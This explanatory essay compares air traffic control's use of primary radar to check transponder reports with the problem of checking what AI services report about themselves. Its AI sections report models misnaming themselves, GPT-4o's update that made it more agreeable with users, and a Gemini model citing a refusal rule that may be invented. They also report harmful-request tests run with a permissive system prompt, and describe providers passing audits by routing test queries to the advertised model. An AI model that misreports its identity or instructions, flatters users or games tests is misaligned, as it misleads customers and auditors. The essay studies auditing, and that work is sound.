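In another incident, controllers without a measured position consulted an estimated one. On 20 September 2024 an Airbus bound for Bordeaux lost its transponder and most of its radio. Civil and military controllers looked it up on Flightradar24, a public website that normally plots ADS-B broadcasts. When the broadcasts stop, the site can keep drawing the aircraft at its last altitude and speed. That day it extended the track in a straight line for 120 seconds, followed the flight plan, then drew a direct line to the airport.

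Two controllers agreed that the aircraft was at 33,000 feet because both were looking at the same estimate. The crew had started descending eight minutes earlier. At about the time the controllers spoke, the Airbus passed 3.2 nautical miles from a British Airways Euroflyer flight, with about 175 feet of vertical separation. About a minute later, the Airbus crew reported passing 12,500 feet. The approach controller had the Airbus on primary radar, which gave its position but could not have revealed the altitude error. The French provider has since warned its controllers about the website but has not banned them from using it.

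The third aircraft, flying from Granada to Amsterdam in January 2025, kept transmitting wrong information. Radar recordings show 224 unwanted changes of its identity code and 85 losses of altitude data. The transponder also sent the IDENT pulse, which controllers request to confirm an aircraft's identity, when nobody had pressed the button. Primary radar would have confirmed the aircraft's position but could not have shown which code was right.

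The BEA found seven similar events on other aircraft, bringing the total to ten in about two years. EASA ordered airlines to correct the software on the A320neo family by 4 December 2026. The investigation will also consider whether controllers should have access to primary radar when a transponder fails. Investigators were still collecting and verifying facts a year after the April 2025 incident, according to the BEA's *Serious incident to the planes Airbus A321 registered PH-YHC operated by Transavia*.

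A case near Bulgaria in 2015 suggests what such access might achieve. An Embraer 170 lost its transponder at 37,000 feet, and the controller responsible didn't notice. A controller in the neighbouring airspace saw an unknown echo on primary radar and directly warned the crew of a Falcon business jet before the two aircraft met. They passed 0.9 nautical miles apart, according to the BEA's summary of the Bulgarian investigation. The warning didn't make the crew safe, because the controller didn't know the other aircraft's height or identity.

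### The losses of June 2014

These failures affected one aircraft at a time, and a controller with spare attention can often work around such a failure. But on 5 and 10 June 2014, many aircraft over central Europe disappeared from radar displays at the same time. EASA's *Annual Safety Review 2014* lists the affected centres as Vienna, Prague, Bratislava, Karlsruhe, Munich, Warsaw and Budapest.

Two transponder models, one made by Honeywell and the other by Rockwell Collins, stopped replying reliably because a source on the ground was interrogating them at rates beyond their design limits. Both models met the standards for transponders, and the aircraft had not developed faults of their own. EASA placed the source in an area east-southeast of Prague with a radius of 60 nautical miles and concluded that it was most probably a system under test or in an unusual mode. It considered weather, military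 exercises and security threats very unlikely causes. The region already had so many ground interrogators that the 1030 MHz frequency was close to saturation.

Czech controllers lost some secondary radar tracks for tens of seconds and others for several minutes. In the Cyprus Mail's *Probe after dozens of aircraft vanish from European radars*, a spokesman said that complete primary radar coverage had kept every aircraft's position visible. Austria brought in extra controllers, who spoke to the affected crews by radio and increased the distances between aircraft. EASA reported reduced capacity and delays in some of the affected sectors.

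Comparing the Czech centre in 2014 with Reims in 2025 gives a fair idea of how much primary radar helps in such a failure. The Czech controllers had usually seen each aircraft's identity and altitude moments before the replies stopped, so they could attach those details to an echo and continue. At Reims the controller knew the identity and altitude from the crew but had no position to attach them to. Primary radar would have been much less help if the outage had lasted for hours, with aircraft climbing, descending and crossing while controllers relied on memory for their identities and altitudes.

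### The collision over Brazil in 2006

On 29 September 2006 an Embraer Legacy business jet and a Gol Boeing 737 collided over the Amazon, and all 154 people on the airliner died. The Legacy landed safely. The controllers had a fallback radar.

The Legacy was flying north-west from Brasília at 37,000 feet. Its flight plan called for 36,000 feet on that leg, but no controller had told the crew to descend. The 737 was coming the other way along the same airway at the same altitude. The Legacy's transponder signal disappeared about 30 miles past Brasília, at 16:02 local time according to Code7700, a website for pilots. The crew had accidentally put the transponder on standby and did not realise.

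The fallback radar could estimate height from the angle of the echo above the horizon. An error of a tenth of a degree in that angle shifts the estimate by about 570 feet at 100 kilometres and 1,700 feet at 300 kilometres, so this kind of radar can easily fail to tell 36,000 feet from 37,000. Brazilian rules did not allow controllers to use this estimate to separate civil aircraft, but the display showed it automatically whenever the transponder's altitude was missing, with a letter Z to distinguish it from a transponder reading.

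The US National Transportation Safety Board's *U.S. Detailed Comments on Draft Final Report of Aircraft Accident* reports that the estimated heights the controller saw happened to suggest a descent to 36,000 feet, and only later became erratic. Another field on the label, which normally showed the altitude a controller had assigned, had already changed to 36,000 to match the flight plan. The Legacy had not descended, but the two figures led the controller to believe it had and to tell the next controller so.

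No controller called the Legacy until 16:26, when it was already out of range of the assigned radio frequency. The collision happened at 16:56, 54 minutes after the transponder signal was lost. Throughout, the controllers relied on a planned vertical gap of 1,000 feet. The reduced-separation rules allow that gap only when an aircraft has a working altitude report and two-way radio, and the Legacy had neither. The NTSB argues that moving the 737 to another level would have removed the risk, even if the controllers could not restore the full 2,000 feet. Its *US Summary Comments* also list the lack of timely action among the deficiencies.

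The Brazilian investigators' *Final Report* (CENIPA, 2008) found fault with both the pilots and the controllers, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary (2009). The American investigators' comments put more weight on air traffic control, because only controllers knew both crews' intentions. Either way, the fallback radar did harm by showing a height that looked like a measurement but was too inaccurate for the decision at hand.

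### The hijackings of 11 September 2001

The crew in Brazil switched off their transponder by accident, but the hijackers of 11 September 2001 deliberately interfered with the transponders on the aircraft they seized. *The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004), from the official American inquiry, shows that the same kind of radar performed very differently across the four flights.

| Flight | Change to the transponder (Eastern time) | What controllers could see | End of the flight |
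|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | Off at 8:21 | Civil controllers followed the echo; military staff searched for it and did not find it in time | World Trade Center, 8:46 |
| United 175 | Code changed twice from 8:47 | The transponder still replied, and a controller noticed the wrong code at 8:51 | World Trade Center, 9:03 |
| American 77 | Off at 8:56 | No echo on the responsible controllers' screens for over eight minutes; Dulles airport controllers saw a fast eastbound echo at 9:32 | Pentagon, 9:37 |
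| United 93 | Off at 9:41 | Cleveland controllers found the echo, checked it against sightings by other pilots and followed it | Pennsylvania, 10:03 |

American 77 is the clearest case of a working radar failing to help controllers. Reconstructions showed that FAA radars had tracked it from the moment its transponder went off. Because of poor primary coverage in the area and the way the software processed the data, the echo did not appear on screens at the Indianapolis centre until 9:05. By then the aircraft had turned back towards Washington, but controllers were searching to the west and south-west, along its original route. It flew east for 36 minutes without anyone recognising it.

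American 11 shows a different weakness, which is that a primary radar echo doesn't identify the aircraft or give its altitude. The FAA's Boston centre reached the military's north-eastern air defence sector at 8:37, nine minutes before the impact. The sector's staff had to look for one unlabelled echo among many, and they were still looking when they heard of the crash. Civil controllers had the right echo but no altitude for it, so they asked nearby pilots what they could see.

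The procedures for hijackings on 11 September 2001 assumed that a hijacked aircraft would be easy to identify and that the hijackers would not try to hide it. None of the four hijacked aircraft sent 7500, the transponder code for a hijacking. The loss of the transponder signal on three of the flights was evidence of trouble, but controllers were used to transponders failing for ordinary reasons and at first treated American 11 as an aircraft with technical problems.

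### Flight MH370

Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 left Kuala Lumpur for Beijing on 8 March 2014 with 239 people on board. The pilots' last radio call came at 01:19 local time, and the flight's symbol disappeared from the Kuala Lumpur controllers' display at 01:21, near the boundary with Vietnamese airspace. Malaysia's *Safety Investigation Report* (2018) could not determine why the transponder stopped.

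Military primary radar recorded the aircraft turning back, crossing the Malay Peninsula and flying north-west over the Strait of Malacca. The last echo came at 02:22, an hour after the transponder signal was lost. A civil primary radar near Kota Bharu also recorded echoes along part of the route. The military judged the aircraft friendly and sent nothing to intercept it.

During that hour, the civil controllers were looking for the aircraft in the other direction. Vietnamese controllers asked about the flight at 01:39, roughly 18 minutes after it disappeared. The airline then told controllers in Kuala Lumpur that the aircraft was in Cambodian airspace, and only at about 03:30 explained that its tracking display had shown a projection of the planned flight. French controllers made the same mistake with Flightradar24 ten years later. Kuala Lumpur's rescue coordination centre did not begin work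 until 05:30, and the first searches concentrated on the South China Sea, east of the peninsula.

Primary radar supplied the best evidence of where MH370 went in its first hour, but only as a recording examined afterwards. If someone had matched the military echo to the missing civil flight by 01:45, controllers would have known that the aircraft had turned back. An interception might then have been possible, though nobody can say whether it would have changed the outcome. Beyond radar range, investigators had to rely on signals between the aircraft and a communications satellite, which led the search to the southern Indian Ocean.

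### False positions

In all these cases the aircraft stopped reporting or sent a wrong code or altitude. An ADS-B broadcast can also contain a false position, because the aircraft received false navigation signals or because someone else is sending the broadcast.

Interference with satellite navigation can make an aircraft's ADS-B reports unreliable. Jamming hides the satellite signals in noise, so the receiver loses its position, and the broadcast can include a warning that its accuracy is poor. In spoofing, the receiver accepts counterfeit signals and computes a plausible but wrong position. The crew believe this position and the ADS-B equipment broadcasts it, so the report is false even though nobody on board intends to deceive. The interference doesn't affect primary radar, or secondary radar that times the transponder's reply, so a large error immediately appears as a difference between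 the broadcast and radar positions. If the broadcast positions of many aircraft jump towards the same place while their radar echoes continue along their routes, the cause is almost certainly interference.

With the errors assumed in the earlier worked example, a broadcast that placed the aircraft 200 metres too far from the radar would usually pass the matching test, although one that was 2 kilometres out would fail on every sweep. An undetected error of 200 metres matters little to controllers, who keep aircraft several kilometres apart, but passing the test does not show that the broadcast is exact.

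The second kind of false position comes from a transmitter on the ground that broadcasts the position of an aircraft that doesn't exist. Primary radar shows no echo there, but a missing echo is convincing only where the radar reliably detects other aircraft of that size at that height. Suppose that a radar detects a real aircraft on 90% of sweeps. If each miss were independent, the chance of five in a row would be 1 in 100,000, and a controller could confidently dismiss the target after less than a minute. But misses are not always independent, because a hill or a wind farm can hide a real aircraft on all five sweeps. Multilateration can do better because it can locate the transmitter itself.

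As with transponder replies, a matching position does not confirm the identity or altitude in the broadcast.

### Whether to keep primary radar

The main argument against primary radar is its cost. The pulse spreads out on the way to the aircraft and the echo spreads out again on the way back, so the returning signal weakens with the fourth power of distance, and doubling the range takes 16 times the power. A transponder's reply travels only one way, so doubling its range takes 4 times the power. Secondary radar, multilateration and ADS-B already supply the position, identity and altitude of nearly every airliner, so for those aircraft the extra money pays for a position that is already known. Primary radar also picks up unwanted echoes.

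European rules require transponders to average at least 5,000 flight hours between failures, and they class the loss of the main Mode S functions as a "minor" condition. According to the BEA, the model on LAV4651 averaged more than 5,000 hours but less than 30,000. At those rates, a fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would have between 100 and 600 failures annually. In most of them somebody notices and the crew selects the second transponder, so the "minor" classification makes sense. It makes much less sense for the few that nobody notices, because the failure then disables the controllers' display, their conflict alarm and other aircraft's collision avoidance at the same time.

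American policy has been to keep primary radar. Before 2001 the FAA planned to retire much of its long-range primary network, but after the September 11 attacks it kept those radars with money from the defence and homeland security departments. In 2010 it published a rule making ADS-B compulsory in most busy airspace, and it planned to keep primary radar in case the equipment on a single aircraft failed. In January 2026 the FAA chose RTX and Indra to replace up to 612 ageing radars, both primary and secondary, by June 2028.

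European countries differ on whether to keep primary radar en route. A 1997 EUROCONTROL standard called for two layers of secondary radar en route but required primary coverage only around major airports. France's en-route centres now work without primary radar, while Maastricht and Brussels still have it. The BEA reports that EUROCONTROL, in its 2014 study, noted that en-route primary radars were going out of service. EUROCONTROL accepted that they could be an effective safeguard, but rated better alerts for controllers and voice reports from pilots among the most effective measures against a total transponder failure.

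The LAV4651 case partly supports that ranking. The aircraft's disappearance produced an alert within half a minute, and a controller who had acted on it would have had almost 20 minutes to find the aircraft by radio. The 2024 and 2025 incidents weaken the argument, because the same fault that silenced the transponder also disrupted the radios. Closer cooperation with the military, EUROCONTROL's other suggestion, looks like the cheapest improvement for such cases. The French armed forces already operate primary radars across the whole country, so a civil centre could receive their picture without building its own network. But if the picture is shared only by telephone, on request, someone must first notice that the aircraft is missing.

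## What an AI system reports about itself, and how reliable the reports are

A customer can receive at least six kinds of report about the system that answers a request. All six are cooperative, but different parties write them.

| Report | Who writes it | What it should describe |
|---|---|---|
| The answer to "Which model are you?" | The model | Its own name and developer |
| Model name returned by the API | The provider's software | The model that handled the request |
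| Dated version string | The provider | One fixed release of a model |
| Configuration identifier | The provider's software | The set-up that handled the request |
| System card | The model's developer | The model's abilities, risks and test results at release |
| Reseller's or router's label | The company that passes the request on | The model it asked for and the host that ran it |

These reports can contradict each other. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), published on 5 February, treats that coding model as highly capable in biology and describes its safeguards. A week later, a paying user who had selected GPT-5.3-Codex noticed that it had become slower during the day and turned on the software's logs. The user posted a log entry in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026) that lists gpt-5.2-2025-12-11 as the responding model. If the log was accurate, the system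 card for the selected model did not apply to the model answering. The log was probably more reliable, but it also came from OpenAI's software, and the user had nothing else to check it against.

### Why a model does not know its own name

A language model answers a question about its name as it answers any other question, with whichever name is likely given its training and the text in its context. It has no file to read the name from, unlike ordinary software, which can store its version number in a file and print it on request.

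Much of a model's training text is older than the model, so it may not contain the model's name, though it mentions many earlier chatbots. *gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview ignores system prompt constraints*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes a related problem. The user had a Gemini model tidy up voice transcripts, and it kept changing "Sonnet 5" to "Sonnet 3.5" and "Opus 4" to "Opus 3". It probably did this because the older names were the ones in its training data.

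A model cannot identify itself unless its developers teach it its name with further training, according to *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024). One of the paper's examples is Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek. Spark had once given a user an OpenAI link when asked about its API, and people suspected that iFlytek had relabelled ChatGPT as its own. By the time Li and colleagues tested it, Spark answered every identity question with the same few sentences about iFlytek. The answer was correct, but Spark would probably give the same memorised answer after the model was quantized or given a new filter, so the answer could not alert a customer to either change.

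The system prompt can also give the model a name, true or false. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked models questions such as "Which version of Claude are you?" without telling them which models they were. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash answered that they were Claude 2.0. The question was leading, but a model that could look up its own name would have corrected it.

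They then added one line to the system prompt identifying which model it was. To measure the effect, they gave each model two model names and a list of words such as "I", "mine" and "they", and had it write one of the names beside each word. When the line correctly identified GPT-4o, it matched "GPT" with the first-person words and "Gemini" with the others 98% of the time. When the line identified it as Gemini, the figure fell to 6%. The effect was smaller for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which fell from 81% to 44% when the line identified it as GPT.

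This limits what a customer can learn by asking. Suppose a provider advertises model A but might be running a cheaper model B. Let p be the chance that A gives its name as A, and q the chance that B does. If the answer is "A", the odds that A is really running are multiplied by

p / q

A provider that serves B can put "You are A" in the system prompt. Both p and q may then be close to 1, in which case the answer barely changes the odds.

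A detailed answer is no more reliable. In *How can I know what model I'm actually using?*, another post on Google's forum, a user of the company's Antigravity coding tool quotes a model's explanation of how a "broker" redirects requests for Claude to other models. The user thought the explanation was too coherent to be a hallucination and said the behaviour was perfectly reproducible. Reproducibility suggests that something differs between the tool's modes, perhaps only the system prompt, but it doesn't support the broker story, because the model could only have repeated something in the prompt or produced something plausible.

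### How often models name the wrong developer

Li and colleagues made an early count of models that misidentify themselves. They asked each of 27 models up to 77 questions about its identity, often in a language foreign to the model's home country, and stopped testing a model at the first sign of confusion. Seven models (26%) showed confusion about their identity. The researchers also collected older cases, including Google's Gemini-Pro claiming in Chinese to be Baidu's Wenxin, and GPT-4 identifying itself as GPT-3.

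Li and colleagues tested whether the confused models were copies by comparing how often each used different parts of speech. The patterns differed clearly, and the researchers concluded that the models were hallucinating. The comparison makes it unlikely that one company was reselling another's model. It is weaker evidence against partial copying, because a model trained on some of ChatGPT's answers could pick up the name without the style.

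*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 of 41 models (27%) named a developer other than their own in a January 2026 snapshot. That is almost the same rate as in 2024, but the models and methods were different, so the match may well be a coincidence.

To make mistakes more likely, Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, wrote 12 prompts that approach the question indirectly. One asks the model to imagine a museum exhibit about itself, 50 years from now, and to complete the sentence on the information panel about who developed it. If the model evades the question, another AI model asks up to three follow-ups, each more direct than the last. Krishna and Jain ran every prompt ten times, for a total of 120 conversations per model, or 90 for models that could not take the three prompts with images.

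A further AI model judged whether each conversation contained a correct identity, a direct false claim, a hedged or role-played false claim, or no clear answer. The main score is the share of direct false claims:

direct false claims / all conversations

The rate at which models misidentified themselves ranged from 0% to 82% across 16 models. MiniMax-M2.5 had the highest rate, which rose to 96% when hedged claims were included. GPT-5.4-Nano, Grok-4.1-fast and Llama-3.3-70B were close to zero. The rate fell sharply in newer versions of two model families. Moonshot's Kimi dropped from 61% in version 2.5 to 11% in version 2.6, and Alibaba's Qwen dropped from 74% in 3.5-Plus to 14% in 3.6-Plus. Models that misidentified themselves mostly claimed to come from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

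These are failure rates under pressure, and Krishna and Jain expect models to do adequately when asked directly. They had no human annotators, and when they checked some of the judge's verdicts, they found it inconsistent about which false claims were direct. They also reached the models through OpenRouter, a company that forwards requests to many hosts, so they relied on someone else's label for the "correct" identity in each test. That probably didn't affect the results much, since a host has little reason to answer a request for a cheap open model with an expensive one from Anthropic.

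A wrong name is therefore poor evidence that a provider has swapped the model. MiniMax-M2.5 would have given a false name in most of these conversations even if the host was honestly serving it. A wrong name would be more suspicious, and a reason to test further, if the advertised model rarely misnamed itself.

### Version strings

A version string comes from people who know which model they released, so it doesn't depend on whether the model can identify itself correctly. But it can go out of date. Many providers offer both an alias, such as gpt-4o, which they can point to a newer release, and a dated string, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which should always refer to the same release.

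In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o noticeably more likely to agree with users, and OpenAI withdrew it within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that the model's name in ChatGPT stayed the same throughout. Someone who had tested GPT-4o a week earlier could not tell from the name whether the results still applied.

Ristea and Mavroudis split a claim such as "model X refuses these requests" into two parts. One is that some configuration refused the requests when somebody tested it. The other is that people who use the name X later will reach that same configuration. They call the claim "bound" if the name keeps referring to that configuration over the whole period, region and group of users for which people will rely on the claim. An unbound claim can be true of the system the testers saw but useless to a customer who can't tell whether that system is still running.

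In *Did gemini-3.1-pro-preview change in July 2026?* (2026), a user who had kept the same settings since April reports that scores for short audio clips have become less consistent. The user asks Google whether it changed the model under that name, and whether it offers a name that always refers to the same model. Less consistent scores alone don't show that the model changed, since different clips or changed serving software could also cause them.

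### OpenAI's configuration identifier

A more detailed report might solve the problem. OpenAI returns a short code called system_fingerprint with answers from one of its APIs, and says the code identifies the configuration that handled the request. The company has advised developers to treat a change in the code as a sign that the system has changed.

Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes between 11 March and 10 May 2026, 11,600 for each of six model names. They sent requests in batches of 100, about two batches a day for each name, and kept the prompt, account and settings the same throughout. They set the temperature to 0, which turns off random sampling, and fixed the seed, a number that controls any remaining random choices. Any variation in the code therefore had to come from OpenAI's side.

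| Model name | Share of the commonest code | Different codes |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

The shares show how little use the code would be to someone comparing two requests. If the codes for one name have shares p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance that two randomly chosen observations match is

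p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

This sum can't be larger than the largest share. Even for gpt-4o-2024-05-13, the steadiest of the six names, two observations randomly picked from the two months would have different codes at least 81% of the time. For gpt-4.1, that minimum is almost 93%. A developer who investigated every change would be investigating constantly, and would probably learn to ignore the code, much as the French controllers learned to delete lost-track markers.

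A new code doesn't necessarily mean new weights, because the code covers the whole configuration, which can include the serving software and hardware as well as the model. For example, one set of weights running on four types of machine, with eight software releases over two months and four combinations of other settings, would have 4 × 8 × 4 = 128 configurations, about as many as there are codes for gpt-4o-2024-08-06. OpenAI has not published the real breakdown. OpenAI also decides what goes into the code, so a new filter or system prompt might not change it.

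The codes could help a customer work out which release an alias leads to, provided OpenAI generates them honestly. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 codes with gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which is 88% of the alias's codes and 94% of the dated version's. This overlap fits OpenAI's documentation, which said the alias pointed to the August release at the time. The other two dated versions of GPT-4o shared no codes with any other name.

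Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that none of the six names is stable enough, including the dated ones. This conclusion goes a little further than their data. They define a name as unstable when it leads to *materially* different configurations, and a change of code doesn't show whether the answers would change in any way that matters. The data do establish that the code can't be used to show that a system has stayed the same. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated, and its newer Responses API leaves it out.

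### One Gemini name, two routes

In June 2026, a researcher tested behaviour instead of codes by sending 100 harmful requests to gemini-3.1-pro-preview both directly to Google and through OpenRouter at the same time. Both routes used the same sampling settings and the same system prompt, which told the model to follow even harmful instructions. Eleven language models from different developers graded the answers. By their median rating, the answers were harmful on 57% of the requests through OpenRouter and 12% through Google.

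The researcher repeated the test three days later and found that the gap was not an accident of one run. The repeat used a simpler measure, the number of answers in which the model marked the request as accepted. OpenRouter's total was 57 out of 100 both times, although 36 individual requests switched between acceptance and refusal. As a control, the researcher sent both copies of each request through OpenRouter. Of the 83 requests with two usable answers, the model accepted 16 on each side, so the procedure itself did not create a gap.

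OpenRouter also let the researcher choose between two Google services, which it labelled Vertex and AI Studio. By the same simple count, Vertex accepted 27 of the requests and AI Studio accepted 2. The count may have missed a few AI Studio acceptances, but far too few to explain the difference. Both services returned the same version string, gemini-3.1-pro-preview-20260219.

Results under that string also changed over time. Over twelve days, the OpenRouter route accepted 57, 57, 35, 39 and then 19 of the same 100 requests. The 95% confidence interval is about 47 to 66 for the first result and 13 to 28 for the last, so random variation between answers is unlikely to explain the whole drop. A change in which host received the requests could explain it, even if the weights stayed the same.

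The model's explanations also differed by route. In 73% of refusals through Google's own API, it cited a "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that was not in the researcher's system prompt. The share was about 10% through the AI Studio route and zero through Vertex. Google may add such a rule where customers can't see it, or the model may have made it up. Customers can't tell which, so the model's account of its instructions needs as much caution as its account of its name.

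The experiment tested one model name on one router, mostly with one answer per request, and was run only once on each later date. Language models graded the answers, although the researcher checked 32 by hand and agreed with every grade. The labels Vertex and AI Studio were OpenRouter's own. The researcher couldn't see what OpenRouter sent on to Google, so an instruction added at that stage could have produced the gap even if both routes used identical weights. The experiment is good evidence that a name and a dated string can fail to determine a system's safety behaviour, but it doesn't show how common this failure is.

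### Different hosts under one name

Hosts that run openly published models compete on price, which gives them a reason to run the same model more cheaply. *Not pinning your OpenRouter provider*, a July 2026 post on the discussion site LessWrong, gives the example of Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta published at 16 bits per weight. On OpenRouter, the most expensive host ran it at 8 bits, a cheaper one at 16, and the cheapest at 8, so paying more did not guarantee the original precision. OpenRouter's documentation says that it may switch between hosts, but many researchers had not realised that this could affect their results.

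Bad hosting affected at least one published result. In a 2025 paper at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, Arun Jose reported that reasoning models sometimes write their reasoning in illegible text. In April 2026 the blogger nostalgebraist revisited the experiment and found that legibility depended heavily on the host, even among hosts that appeared to use the same 8-bit format. Jose accepted that bad hosting had contaminated the results and that the paper no longer had good evidence for some of its claims. Critics of the LessWrong post objected, with some justification, to its aggregate statistics, which an AI model had compiled, but Jose's concession doesn't depend on those statistics.

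A larger sample won't necessarily help, because a router doesn't choose hosts at random. Suppose a researcher measures a model's normal behaviour on Monday and tests a new instruction on Tuesday. If Monday's host has gone offline, the router sends Tuesday's requests to another host, and the difference between hosts looks like an effect of the instruction. Using the same host for both tests removes this source of error, but not all others. One commenter found that Claude Opus 4.6 put stray words before a numerical answer when requested through OpenRouter with Anthropic as the host, but not when requested directly from Anthropic. Nobody in the discussion established why.

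### Errors inside a provider

A provider can also send requests to the wrong place within its own service. In August 2025 users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain of worse answers. According to InfoQ's summary of the company's explanation, *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), one of three faults sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report, states that engineers had configured those servers for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once.

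The fault began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the fault much more common from 29 August, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. In the early weeks, a customer who sent 100 test questions could expect the fault to affect fewer than one of them.

Even that calculation assumes every request had the same chance of going wrong, but the routing was "sticky", so a user whose request had reached the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. One customer could test the service thoroughly and find nothing while another kept getting poor answers. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one misrouted message.

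The other two faults corrupted answers on one type of chip. Anthropic runs Claude on three types, and the faults overlapped in time while producing different symptoms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. In its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanks users for detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs and says it never deliberately lowers quality in response to demand. The technical explanation fits that statement, though outsiders can't check the company's intentions.

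Nothing in these accounts suggests that customers who asked for Sonnet 4 got another model's weights. The system they used was faulty even though its name was correct. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes a similar problem from spring 2026. Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code in March and April, each reaching a different group of users on its own schedule. The changes did not affect the weights or the API, so even a perfect check of the weights would have found nothing wrong.

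### Ignorant, stale and false reports

An *ignorant* report comes from a source that has no access to the fact it reports. The clearest case is a model that gives its name from training data. A router's report can also be ignorant, if the router repeats a host's description without testing it. The equivalent in aviation is the flight-tracking website that kept drawing an Airbus along its planned route after the plane had stopped broadcasting. An ignorant report may happen to be right, but asking the source again, or asking a cleverer question, does not give it access to the fact.

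A *stale* report was accurate once, but the system has changed since. A safety result for GPT-4o became stale when OpenAI updated the model in April 2025, and a system card becomes stale if the developer later changes the filters it describes. The remedy is for the developer to keep a record of changes that customers can see and to run new tests after important changes. Anthropic's misrouting was harder to deal with because the company didn't know that its description of the service was no longer true for some requests.

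A *false* report comes from someone who knows the facts and misstates them. A host might advertise 16-bit weights but run 4-bit ones to save money. Auditors of unofficial API resellers look for such substitutions. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a subtler version, in which a provider changes the system and then adjusts it to give the old answers to testers' usual questions. Large developers have reputations to lose, and one commenter on the LessWrong post offered odds of 100 to 1 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon would not deliberately swap or degrade a model. That seems reasonable for those companies, but it offers little reassurance about an unknown reseller. A digital signature alone would not help, since a provider can sign a false report.

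If a host lists a model at 16 bits and runs it at 8, the label could be a router's guess, an entry nobody updated after a change, or a lie. Customers usually can't tell which, because the model's answers are the same in all three cases. The cause matters for deciding whether to trust the company again, but a hospital that wants to know whether last month's safety test still applies has to find out whether the system has changed, whatever the reason.

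## What could serve as primary radar for an AI system

A radar echo is a good check on an aircraft's reported position for four reasons. A measurement that checks an AI service would have to meet the same conditions:

- The checked party does not send it. An aircraft reflects a radar pulse whether or not its crew cooperates.
- The checked party cannot cheaply set it. A pilot may be able to hide from the radar but cannot easily move the echo.
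- It does not share a source of error with the report. The pilot's altimeter is a poor check on the transponder's altitude when both take their air from the same static ports.
- The claim constrains the quantity measured. A reported position predicts where the echo will appear, but a callsign predicts nothing about it.

A check can meet some of these conditions and still be useless. An inspector could clamp a meter to a server's power cable and get a reading that the operator doesn't send and would find hard to fake. But the reading can't test the operator's claim that the system prompt allows medical advice, because the server would draw much the same power if the prompt forbade it.

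Or suppose a customer suspects a reseller of swapping models and compares today's answers with some recorded last month. If last month's answers came through the same reseller, the wrong model may have produced both sets. The answers would then agree, and the customer would not detect the swap.

The table applies the conditions to six claims a provider might make. Each entry gives the most a check could reveal. In recomputation, a checker runs the same request on a trusted copy of the model and compares the results. An attestation is a statement, signed with a hardware key, about which software and data a machine has loaded.

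| Claim | Answers | Response timing | Power draw | Network traffic | Recomputation | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model identity | Likely match with a reference model | Rough size | Kind of work, not which model | Closest of several recorded services | Yes | Yes |
| Version | If behaviour changed | If speed changed | No | If the form or speed of answers changed | Yes | Yes |
| Quantization | Sometimes | A hint, from faster tokens | A hint, from energy use | A hint, through timing | Yes, if the effect exceeds ordinary rounding differences | Yes |
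| System prompt | Through its effects | Very little | No | Only through the answers | If the provider discloses the prompt | If the statement covers it |
| Filters | Through refusals | Perhaps an extra delay | No | Only through the answers and delays | If the checker can run the filters too | If the statement covers them |
| Tools enabled | Through a task that needs the tool | Pauses while a tool runs | No | Calls to outside services, seen from the provider's side | If the provider kept the tools' outputs | If the statement covers them |
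| Can the provider set the evidence? | Yes | Partly, by adding delay | Only by changing the work, if the checker owns the meter | Partly, by padding or delaying packets | No, if the checker's copy is genuine | Only by defeating the hardware's protection |

Power draw is the most like a radar echo in its independence, but it reveals the least about whether the system's claims about itself are true. The system's answers are the most informative evidence available without the provider's help, although the provider still produces all of them. The system prompt, filters and tools are especially hard to check through physical measurements because they usually add little to the computation needed to run the model.

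### Why an answer is not an echo

A radar echo comes back because metal reflects radio waves, but an AI system's answer comes from the provider's machines, which process the question first.

Comparing answers can work well when the provider is honest. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), for instance, used only single-token answers to test 165 models and had an error rate of 7.3%. A dishonest provider can defeat such a test cheaply if it recognises the questions. Suppose it advertises a large model but serves a small one that costs a tenth as much to run. If one request in a thousand is a test, the provider can pass every test by sending just those requests to the large model. This raises its average cost from 10% to 10.09% of what it would cost to use the large model for every request.

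Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that no test based on questions can defeat a provider that has optimised against it. They advise testers to make their questions look like ordinary traffic and to send them from varied accounts and places, a disguise that radar operators do not need.

Testing an AI system by its answers is closest to an air traffic controller ordering a pilot to turn. The test is only partly independent because a provider can choose which of its many models responds, while a pilot has only one aircraft to turn.

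Some answers are expensive to fake, however. A small model cannot recall facts it has no room to store. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, turns this limit into a test of size. A model can't work out a museum's founding year by reasoning, so the year has to be somewhere in its weights, and earlier experiments put a model's capacity at roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per weight. If a model has stored F facts of b bits each, and can hold k bits per weight, its number of weights N must satisfy

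N ≥ F × b / k

A year between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9 bits to store, so a model that stored a billion such years would need at least 2.25 billion weights, even at 4 bits per weight.

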